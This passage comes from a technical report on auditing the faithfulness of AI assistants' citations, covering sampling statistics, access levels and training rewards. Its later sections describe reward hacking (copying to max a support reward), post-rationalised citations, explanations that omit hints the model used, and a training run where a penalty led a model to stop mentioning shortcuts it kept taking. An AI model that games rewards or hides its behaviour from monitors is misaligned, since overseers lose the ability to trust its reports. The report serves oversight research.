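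The result is very sensitive to the error rates. If the auditor believed that the score cleared 75% of the faithful citations, the corrected rate would be zero. If the auditor believed 85%, it would be 18%. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the resulting uncertainty. With $n$ scored citations, $m_1$ known unfaithful citations used to measure the sensitivity and $m_0$ known faithful ones used to measure the specificity, it is

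$$\text{Var}(\hat{\pi}) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \pi^2\,\dfrac{s_e(1-s_e)}{m_1} + (1-\pi)^2\,\dfrac{s_p(1-s_p)}{m_0}}{(s_e + s_p - 1)^2}$$

With 100 citations known to be faithful and 100 known to be unfaithful, the estimate of 10% has a margin of about 15 points either way. Scoring an unlimited number of citations would only reduce the margin to 14 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, which applies to nine citations in ten. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest running a small pilot, then labeling more of whichever kind of citation contributes most to the uncertainty. In this example, that would mean using about 177 faithful citations and 23 unfaithful ones, which would still leave a margin of 12.5 points.

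*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that corrected rates become unstable when the denominator of the correction, $s_e + s_p - 1$, is small. The denominator is 1 for a perfect score, 0 for a useless one and 0.5 in the example. The paper also shows that error rates measured on one model may not apply to another. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, the denominator was 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5. Using the same error rates for two models can reverse which one appears better, as happened in the biology test. The hospital's auditor should therefore measure the error rates on the hospital's own assistant.

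The cases used in an audit should come from a random sample of the AI's citations. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that error rates from a conveniently available set can mislead if some kinds of content are harder to judge. It also shows that when true cases are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make many detections wrong. If one item in 1,000 is a true case and the labeller wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, about half of the detections are false.

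The correction doesn't work if the detector finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines a model that checked transaction agents for errors, argues that a reported failure rate of 0% places no limit on the true rate unless someone labels cases independently. It also points out that the detection rate must use the same unit as the failure rate being corrected. An auditor who knows how often a score catches an unfaithful answer can't use that figure to correct a rate per citation.

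### Testing flagged and unflagged citations

A better use of 200 reliance tests is to split them between the two groups. The auditor tests 100 random flagged citations and finds 28 failures, then tests 100 random unflagged ones and finds four. Weighting each result by the size of its group gives

$$0.25 \times 0.28 + 0.75 \times 0.04 = 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.10$$

The estimate is still 10%, but its margin of error is 3.6 points instead of 15. The auditor doesn't need to know the sensitivity or specificity. Measuring the sensitivity on 100 known failures would also take a lot of work, since at this failure rate the auditor would have to test about 1,000 random citations to find them.

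Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, propose this kind of two-stage sampling for social media companies to estimate how much harmful content they miss. They note that a poor classifier makes the sampling less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, because people decide the final labels. In their simulation, the best version needed about half as many labels as simple random sampling. The saving is smaller in the hospital example, where a simple random sample would need about 263 tests to reach the same margin and using the score saves roughly a quarter of them.

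Wei and colleagues also divide the cases into more than two groups by score, and test a few from each group before deciding how to divide the remaining tests among them. Groups with a failure rate near 0% or 100% need few tests. But using too many groups wastes effort on these initial tests, and with only 200 tests the hospital's auditor would gain little from more than two groups.

Without the weights, the auditor would report 32 failures in 200 tests, or 16%. The auditor would also conclude that the score flags 88% of failures (28 of 32), when it flags 70%. *Counting the Uncounted* makes the general point that the way researchers choose a validation sample determines which error rates they can estimate from it.

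Small counts need a suitable confidence interval. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) shows that with small samples and extreme rates, the textbook formula can produce 95% confidence intervals that contain the true value in only 60% of samples or fewer. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives Anglin recommends, runs from 1.6% to 9.8% for four failures in 100. The 750 unflagged citations could therefore include between 12 and 74 failures.

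Undetermined cases can add far more uncertainty than this. Suppose 20 tests in each group had been unclear, and the rest had found 22 failures among the flagged citations and three among the unflagged ones. Dropping the unclear cases would give a failure rate of 9.7%. If all the unclear citations were faithful, the rate would be 8%, and if none were, it would be 28%. The auditor should report this range next to the main estimate and try to narrow it with another kind of test. Running the same test on more citations wouldn't help, because about a fifth of the results would be unclear too.

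*Cited but Unused* reports an attempt to estimate the rate from the distribution of scores, without running the tests. The estimate was far too high, and even with 150 labelled cases the average error was 4.2 points, which is too much when the rates themselves range from 1% to 16%.

### When a warning is worth showing

The hospital might want to show staff a warning beside each flagged citation. A false warning wastes some of their time, and a missed failure leaves them with a mistaken idea of where an answer came from. Let a false warning cost 1 and a miss cost $c$. A correct warning then saves $c$. If a share $P$ of the warnings is correct, the average gain per warning is

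$$Pc - (1 - P)$$

which is positive only above the threshold given earlier:

$$P > \frac{1}{1+c}$$

In the example $P$ is 0.28, so $c$ must exceed $0.72/0.28$, or about 2.6. The totals give the same answer, because the 70 correct warnings prevent $70c$ of harm and the 180 false ones cause 180. If both errors were equally harmful, the hospital would be better off with no warnings, because it would make 100 errors without them and 210 with them (180 false warnings and 30 misses).

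When misses and false flags counted equally, flagging did not reduce the total error for any of the six models in *Cited but Unused*. The one apparent gain came from another dataset and was based on four flags, three of them correct. When the two kinds of error counted unequally, the largest reduction in total error was 46%, for the 14-billion-weight model. That reduction required counting a miss as five times as bad as a false flag and flagging 35% of the claims.

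The rule compares showing every warning with showing none, which isn't enough to choose a cut-off. Suppose 25 of the 50 most suspicious citations are failures, which leaves 45 failures among the other 200 flagged citations, or 22.5%. If a missed failure does twice as much harm as a false warning, a group of warnings is worth showing only if at least a third of them are correct, so the hospital should show the first 50 and drop the others.

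A score that is too inaccurate for warnings can still help select citations for testing. Testing all 250 flagged citations would find 70 failures, or one for every 3.6 tests, compared with one for every ten in random testing. The hospital could then warn staff only about confirmed failures. The score takes little enough compute for this use, since it needs only two passes through the model per claim, without generating a new answer. But 30 failures would remain among the unflagged citations, so the hospital shouldn't label those citations as verified.

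### How many citations to check

The raters check support for 250 of the assistant's citations and find that about 17% fail, close to the medical average. If the citations are independent, the margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.17 \times 0.83}{250}} \approx 0.047$$

or 4.7 points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 22%.

Citations from the same answer usually aren't independent. If the assistant misunderstands a question, most of the citations in that answer may fail together. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation $\rho$, which is 0 when citations in the same answer are no more alike than others and 1 when they all share the same result. With $B$ citations per answer, the variance grows by the design effect:

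$$1 + (B - 1)\rho = 1 + (7 - 1) \times 0.2 = 2.2$$

The margin is multiplied by the square root of this factor, which raises it from 4.7 to 6.9 points. The 250 citations provide about as much information as 114 independent ones.

A correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, but not an extreme one. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examines when models that cite sources name individual people, measured a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. With 20 answers per prompt, its 2,400 observations were worth only 407 independent ones. Khan and Bhuyan had up to seven claims per question, so they calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole questions instead of single claims. Another solution is clustered standard errors, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for tests with related questions. Both methods use the correlation in the data, so the auditor doesn't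 have to guess it.

The 6.9-point margin applies if the raters save time by checking every citation in about 36 answers. If they pick the 250 citations at random from all 143 answers, the margin falls to about 5.3 points because few citations come from the same answer. Checking fewer citations in each of more answers is therefore better, unless opening each new set of guidelines takes most of the time.

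The same formulas can be used to plan the size of an audit. To estimate a rate of 17% to within five points, the auditor needs about 217 independent citations, or 477 if the auditor checks whole answers and the correlation between citations in the same answer is 0.2. Measuring how well a score catches failures takes many more. According to Anglin's calculations, estimating a sensitivity of 70% to within ten points takes 78 true failures. At a failure rate of 10%, the auditor would have to test about 780 random citations to find that many.

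Clustering helps when the auditor compares two systems on the same questions, because comparing them question by question removes the variation that comes from some questions being hard for both. *Who Gets Named* therefore compares models within each prompt, and warns that applying the usual design effect to such a comparison would correct in the wrong direction.

### What access each step needs

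Writers on AI audits commonly distinguish three levels of access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) defines black-box access as the ability to query a model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities of output tokens, and white-box access includes all activations and gradients.

| Step | Access to the model | Other requirements |
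|---|---|---|
| Coding support | None | The answers and the full sources |
| Value substitution, planting and unedited controls | Queries | Control over the sources in the prompt |
| Deleting a passage and comparing new answers | Queries | Control over the sources in the prompt |
| Leave-one-out, ContextCite and changes in entropy | Output probabilities | Ability to score a given answer with and without its sources |
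| Attention, gradients, hidden states and activation patching | Weights, or equivalent access to the internals | Enough computing power to run the model |
| Checking when the system retrieved a source | None | The system's logs |

The main results come from the support codes and the reliance tests, which require only queries. Deeper access mostly provides scores that reduce the number of tests needed, or helps explain why a citation failed. This matters because *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outsiders often get only black-box access, and even that is at the developer's discretion. Queries can also be cheap. Khan and Bhuyan ran their whole study, with 36,690 scored records, on free cloud computers.

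Lack of control over the sources can hinder an audit more than lack of access to the weights. The hospital can edit a copy of its own guidelines, but an outsider can't edit the web pages that a commercial search assistant finds. The outsider could give the same model edited pages through the developer's programming interface, but that would test the model without its usual search component and instructions, so the result might not apply to the product.

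*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) found only marginal gains from deeper access to the model in its experiments, and concluded that outputs can serve as well for some audit tasks if the auditor has enough data and computing power. Deeper access is more useful when the developer has a reason to cheat, because many layers of activations are harder to fake than an output. It would also help in cases that queries can't settle, though no published method can yet reliably tell which source a model used when it could have stated the fact without one.

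### Acting on the results

Each combination of support and reliance calls for a different response from the hospital.

| Support | Reliance | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Yes | Accept the citation, and keep the guideline up to date, since an error in it will probably reach the answer. |
| Full | No | Keep the statement if the guideline is sound. Look for sources that disagree, and test the answer again whenever the guideline changes. |
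| Full | Cannot be determined | Use the guideline to verify the statement, but don't assume that editing it will change the answer. |
| Partial or none | Yes | Correct the statement, then check other answers that use the same guideline for the same misreading. |
| Partial or none | No | Withdraw the unsupported part until someone has verified it from another source. |
| Cannot be determined | Any | Obtain the full source, and treat the statement as unsupported until then. |

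The pattern across many citations also affects what the hospital should fix. If the assistant mostly answers from memory, updating the guidelines may not update its answers. If it often relies on a guideline but misreports it, better documents won't help much, and the hospital should look at how the assistant reads them.

A low average failure rate is weak evidence that any one important citation is sound. Suppose a nurse asks for a child's dose and the score does not flag the citation. Unflagged citations fail 4% of the time in the auditor's sample, but that sample is mostly routine statements, and citations for doses may fail more often. Khan and Bhuyan's rates differed fivefold between datasets for the same model. Even at 4%, an answer with seven unflagged citations has about a 25% chance of containing at least one failure, if failures are independent.

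When an assistant cites a guideline for a dose, someone should check that citation directly, and what to check depends on the decision. The nurse needs to know that the dose is right for this child, so the nurse should read the current guideline, wherever the assistant got the number. The person who maintains the guidelines needs to know whether the assistant's next answer will reflect a corrected dose, and can find out by changing the dose in a test copy and asking the question again.

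## How training changes the sources a model states

An audit describes one version of a model, but developers keep training their models afterward. Further training can change which sources a model cites without changing how it reaches its answers, depending on what the training rewards.

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train models to cite sources. The model writes several answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may depend on whether the answer is correct, whether the cited sources support it, or whether removing the cited text would make the answer less likely. Only the third criterion relates to whether the model relied on the sources it cited.

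### Rewards for correct answers and for support

The three search agents that Khan and Bhuyan studied (Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search) learned from the first kind of score. A program compared the final answer with a reference answer, and R-Search also received credit for steps in its search, but wrong citations did not lower any agent's score.

*DR Tulu* (2025) describes a deep-research agent trained with a reward for citing text that supports its claims. A language model judges whether the text cited for each claim supports it fully (1 point), partially (0.5) or not at all (0). An uncited claim gets 1 point if the judge thinks it needs no citation and 0 if the judge thinks it needs one. The full citation reward also covers precision and whether each citation points to a text the agent retrieved. The paper calls part of this reward "faithfulness", but the judge only compares texts and doesn't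 check whether the agent relied on them.

Developers can also train a model on example answers that already contain citations. *C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to produce the citation number given in each example and tests the result with an entailment model. This too teaches the model which passages match which statements.

A model can earn full marks for support by post-rationalising:

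1. Someone asks for the capital of Germany, and the search component finds a passage that names Berlin.
2. The model writes "Berlin" from memory.
3. It looks for a passage that says the same and cites it.
4. The judge compares the statement with the passage and awards 1 point.
5. Training makes this whole sequence more likely, including steps 2 and 3.

When the model's memory and the passage agree, the model would write the same words and earn the same reward whichever one it used. When the model doesn't know the fact or remembers it wrongly, no passage is likely to support an answer from memory, so the reward favours reading the passage. A support reward therefore probably encourages some reliance on the passage, but mainly for facts the model doesn't already know.

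The rule for uncited claims may discourage honesty. Wallat and colleagues recommend that a model cite nothing when it answers from memory. But a model that does this gets 0 points if the judge thinks the claim needs a citation, and it would get 1 point for attaching a matching passage.

*ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a small model on step 3 alone. The model receives a passage from a published paper, searches for the work its author cited, and earns a reward for finding it. The paper treats this as a proxy for one stage of faithful attribution. But the model is practising how to find a source for a statement that has already been written. The human author may not have relied on the cited work either.

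### What models learn from a support reward

Models can also learn shortcuts to a high score. In *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B with a support reward on ASQA, the set of factual questions used in *Cited but Unused*. The reward rose to 98.9, close to its maximum, while the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. The share of copied sentences nearly doubled within the first half of training. Exact match, which checks for the expected answers, fell from 45.5 to 27.6.

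The training method, GRPO, contributed to this. It compares several answers to the same question and reinforces every sentence of the better ones. In one example, an answer received the full reward although it contained a copied sentence and an empty one, so GRPO reinforced both along with the useful sentence. The paper proposes rewarding sentences individually, so that training reinforces only the useful one.

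Copying differs from post-rationalisation because a copied sentence almost certainly came from the source. Rewarding a model for relying on its sources could therefore encourage copying too, unless the reward also depended on how well the answer served the reader.

### Rewarding the effect of removal

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, reward a model for citing text that its statement depends on. Let $E$ be the cited sentences, $C$ the full context and $r$ the statement. One part of the reward measures how much less likely the statement becomes without the cited sentences, and the other measures how likely it remains with only those sentences:

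$$\text{drop} = \log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

$$\text{hold} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)$$

When the two are added, the terms for the full context cancel:

$$\text{reward} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

In the earlier dam example, the model's probability of answering "87 metres" was 0.95 with both passages A and B, 0.94 with either alone and 0.05 with neither. Suppose the context also contains an irrelevant passage D that doesn't affect these probabilities.

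| Cited passages | Reward |
|---|---|
| A only, or B only | $\ln 0.94 - \ln 0.94 = 0$ |
| A and B | $\ln 0.95 - \ln 0.05 \approx 2.94$ |
| A, B and D | $\ln 0.95 - \ln 0.05 \approx 2.94$ |
| D only | $\ln 0.05 - \ln 0.95 \approx -2.94$ |

The reward handles copies better than leave-one-out does, because citing both passages gets a high score. But adding the irrelevant passage does not lower the score, and citing A alone gets no reward even if the model took the height from A.

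The reward also barely distinguishes between citations when the model already knows the answer. If the probability of "Berlin" is 0.99 with or without the passages, every possible citation scores about zero. SelfCite therefore does little to discourage post-rationalised citations when they are most likely.

Chuang and colleagues first used the reward without training. For each statement, the model proposed ten citations, and the program kept the one with the highest reward. They then trained the model on 2,000 documents and questions to prefer the selected citations to its original ones. The statements were the same in both versions, so the training taught the model to choose better citations for what it had written but didn't directly teach it to rely more on its sources.

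On a benchmark of long documents, the average citation F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 73.8 to 77.9 after training. Selecting among ten citations from the trained model raised the score to 79.1. The answers remained about as accurate. GPT-4o judged the citations by whether they supported the statements, so the gain doesn't show that the model more often cited the text it had used.

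The model also learned to cite too much, because the selected citations tended to be slightly longer than the originals. When it was trained on them directly, its F1 score on one set of questions fell from 64.1 to 60.5. Chuang and colleagues fixed this by adding random nearby sentences to the rejected citations, so that length no longer distinguished good examples from bad ones, and the score rose to 71.5. With 8,000 training examples instead of 2,000, however, the score was only 64.4 and the citations were nearly twice as long.

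### Search agents compared with their base model

Training with a reward that doesn't depend on citations might still improve them by making the model better at searching and reading. Khan and Bhuyan tested this by using the planting probe to compare the three search agents with their base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives the base model's rate of moved citations and the change for each agent, in percentage points with 95% intervals. A negative change means fewer citations moved.

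| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | −1.2 (−6.9 to 4.2) | 0.1 (−3.9 to 4.2) | 0.7 (−4.6 to 5.0) |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 4.3 (−0.5 to 9.7) | −1.6 (−5.1 to 2.3) | 3.1 (−1.4 to 7.3) |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | −0.9 (−4.9 to 3.2) | −1.2 (−4.9 to 2.5) | 3.8 (−0.3 to 8.0) |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 1.3 (−0.5 to 3.0) | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.2) | 3.0 (1.2 to 4.8) |

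None of the agents improved measurably. R-Search did worse on RAGTruth, where its rate was about twice the base model's. The p-value was 0.002 after a correction for testing three agents, and multiplying it by four to account for the four sets of questions gives 0.008. But the difference was smaller and not significant when Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in random passages (1.8 points) or counted any citation of the altered passage (2.3 points). R-Search probably got slightly worse on these questions, but this is weak evidence that its training method generally harms citations.

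Khan and Bhuyan conclude that rewarding correct answers "buys nothing in citation faithfulness", but their data don't support a claim that strong. The study was likely to detect only differences of about seven points or more, which on Natural Questions and HAGRID would mean halving the base model's rate. Search-R1 could have cut the rate on Natural Questions by almost half without the study detecting it. On RAGTruth, the base rate was only 2.9%, so a seven-point improvement was impossible, but the intervals rule out a drop of more than 0.7 points for Search-R1 and ReSearch.

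Khan and Bhuyan also switched off the agents' search tools and gave every model the same five passages, so that differences in search couldn't affect the comparison. Agents that choose their own evidence might cite it differently. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The questions it did answer may have been easier or harder to cite sources for.

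The agents had trained on search tasks as well as with reinforcement learning, so they differed from the base model in two ways. Comparing them with a version trained on the same data without reinforcement learning would separate the two effects. The planting probe tests how a model chooses a citation, so its results could have stayed the same even if the agents had come to rely more on passages for their answers.

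### Whether models mention hints

Overseers also read the explanations and reasoning that models write. Researchers test these explanations by adding a hint to a question, such as "The correct answer is option B", and checking whether the model follows the hint and says that it did. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that found such explanations often unreliable, including a 2025 study by Chen and others (a different team from the one that measured citation fidelity).

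Afolabi and colleagues gave three models from 2025 a set of 100 multiple-choice medical questions and tested how they responded to hints that suggested an answer. When the hint was wrong, Claude 4.1 Opus chose the suggested answer for 80% of the questions, ChatGPT-5 for 74% and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 85%. Claude mentioned the hint in its explanation in 51% of cases, and the other two models almost never did.

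The 51% includes explanations in which Claude rejected the hint. If Claude mentioned the hint in all 20 of the answers that didn't follow it, it mentioned the hint in only 31 of the 80 that did, or 39%. If it mentioned the hint in none of the 20, the rate for the 80 was 64%. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) avoids this problem by counting only cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. It also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, so the omission alone may not prove that an explanation is unfaithful.

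Whether a model discloses that it used a hint depends on the model and the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study, limited to one type of hint, in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than non-reasoning models. The models in both studies are now old, so their rates are poor estimates for current models.

Afolabi and colleagues also removed the details behind individual reasoning steps from the questions. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer, which they take as a sign that the explanations were often unfaithful. But as with deleted passages, the model may have used a detail even if it could reach the same answer without it.

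### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Training can change what a model discloses. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

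Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% refers to how often words about such shortcuts appeared. Over the same period, features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. This was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't reach the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention shortcuts less, though there was only one run of each kind.

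This could mislead an overseer. As a rough example, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end. It would have mentioned about 89 of the 100 and 80 of the 126. An overseer who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would see a decline of about 10%, while the true number rose by 26%.

These findings apply only partly to citations. A hint that changes an answer but isn't mentioned in the explanation is like a source that influences an answer but isn't cited. But nobody told the models to list every influence, whereas a prompt for citations explicitly requests sources. Omitting a hint also differs from giving a false citation, which is a wrong statement about a source. So neither the 51% for Claude nor the 36.4% for Google's model can be used to estimate how often citations are unfaithful.

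The effect of the penalty is more relevant, because it made the model less likely to report a behaviour but no less likely to engage in it. A support reward that gives no points for uncited claims could similarly lead the model to add citations to answers it still produces from memory. Researchers could test this by measuring, before and after such training, how many answers come from memory and how many of those have citations.

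### When an audit score becomes a training target

Khan and Bhuyan propose adding their probe to the reward. During training, a program would run the probe on the model's answers and penalise the model whenever a citation moved. This needs no judge model and takes little computing power.

A model could earn this reward by learning to cite the passage it used, as intended. It could also learn to ignore stray words at the end of a passage, or to always cite the passage that best matches its answer. The last two would lower the rate of moved citations even if the model still answered from memory, and an auditor could no longer learn much about that model from the probe.

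The hospital example from the previous section shows what this could do to an audit. The attribution score there flagged 70% of unfaithful citations and 20% of faithful ones. Suppose the developer trains the assistant to avoid flags, and the score then flags only 20% of unfaithful citations, while 10% of all citations are still unfaithful. It now flags 20% of the citations in total. An auditor who corrects this using the old error rates gets

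$$\frac{0.20 + 0.80 - 1}{0.70 + 0.80 - 1} = 0$$

and reports that every citation is faithful.

This is the main reason to keep some tests out of training. The earlier experiments support it, since measures other than the reward exposed shortcuts that raised it. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, the reward was nearly perfect while the answers got worse. Chuang and colleagues noticed the excessive citations because they also measured precision and length.

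There is also a good case for training on faithfulness directly. Citations are part of the answer, and readers need them to be accurate. If no reward depends on whether a model relied on the sources it cites, training puts little pressure on the model to cite them faithfully, and the search agents didn't measurably improve at this. Google's penalty punished the model for disclosing a shortcut, whereas a well-designed faithfulness reward would compare the model's report with evidence of what influenced the answer.

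A reward that simply favoured answers that change when someone edits a source would teach the model to accept false documents, which search agents already do too often. A better reward would give the model credit for having cited the source if its answer follows the edit, or for having said that it answered from memory if its answer stays the same. Even this reward would wrongly flag some good citations when a model has several sources for a fact. In an audit, that mistake wastes a reader's time, but in training it teaches the model to drop a good citation.

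The two cases are compatible if developers train with one kind of test and auditors use another. For example, a developer might reward a model for citing sources whose removal changes its answer, while an auditor replaces facts in the sources. Using the same test with new questions would offer less protection, because a model can learn to detect a type of edit. Qwen2.5-14B flagged about a quarter of the altered dates without being trained to.

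The developer also has to avoid using the reserved test to decide which model to release. If a developer tries 20 versions and picks the one with the best score, the test has influenced the result even though no version was trained on it. An outside auditor can prevent this by keeping the test private and running it only after the developer has chosen a version.
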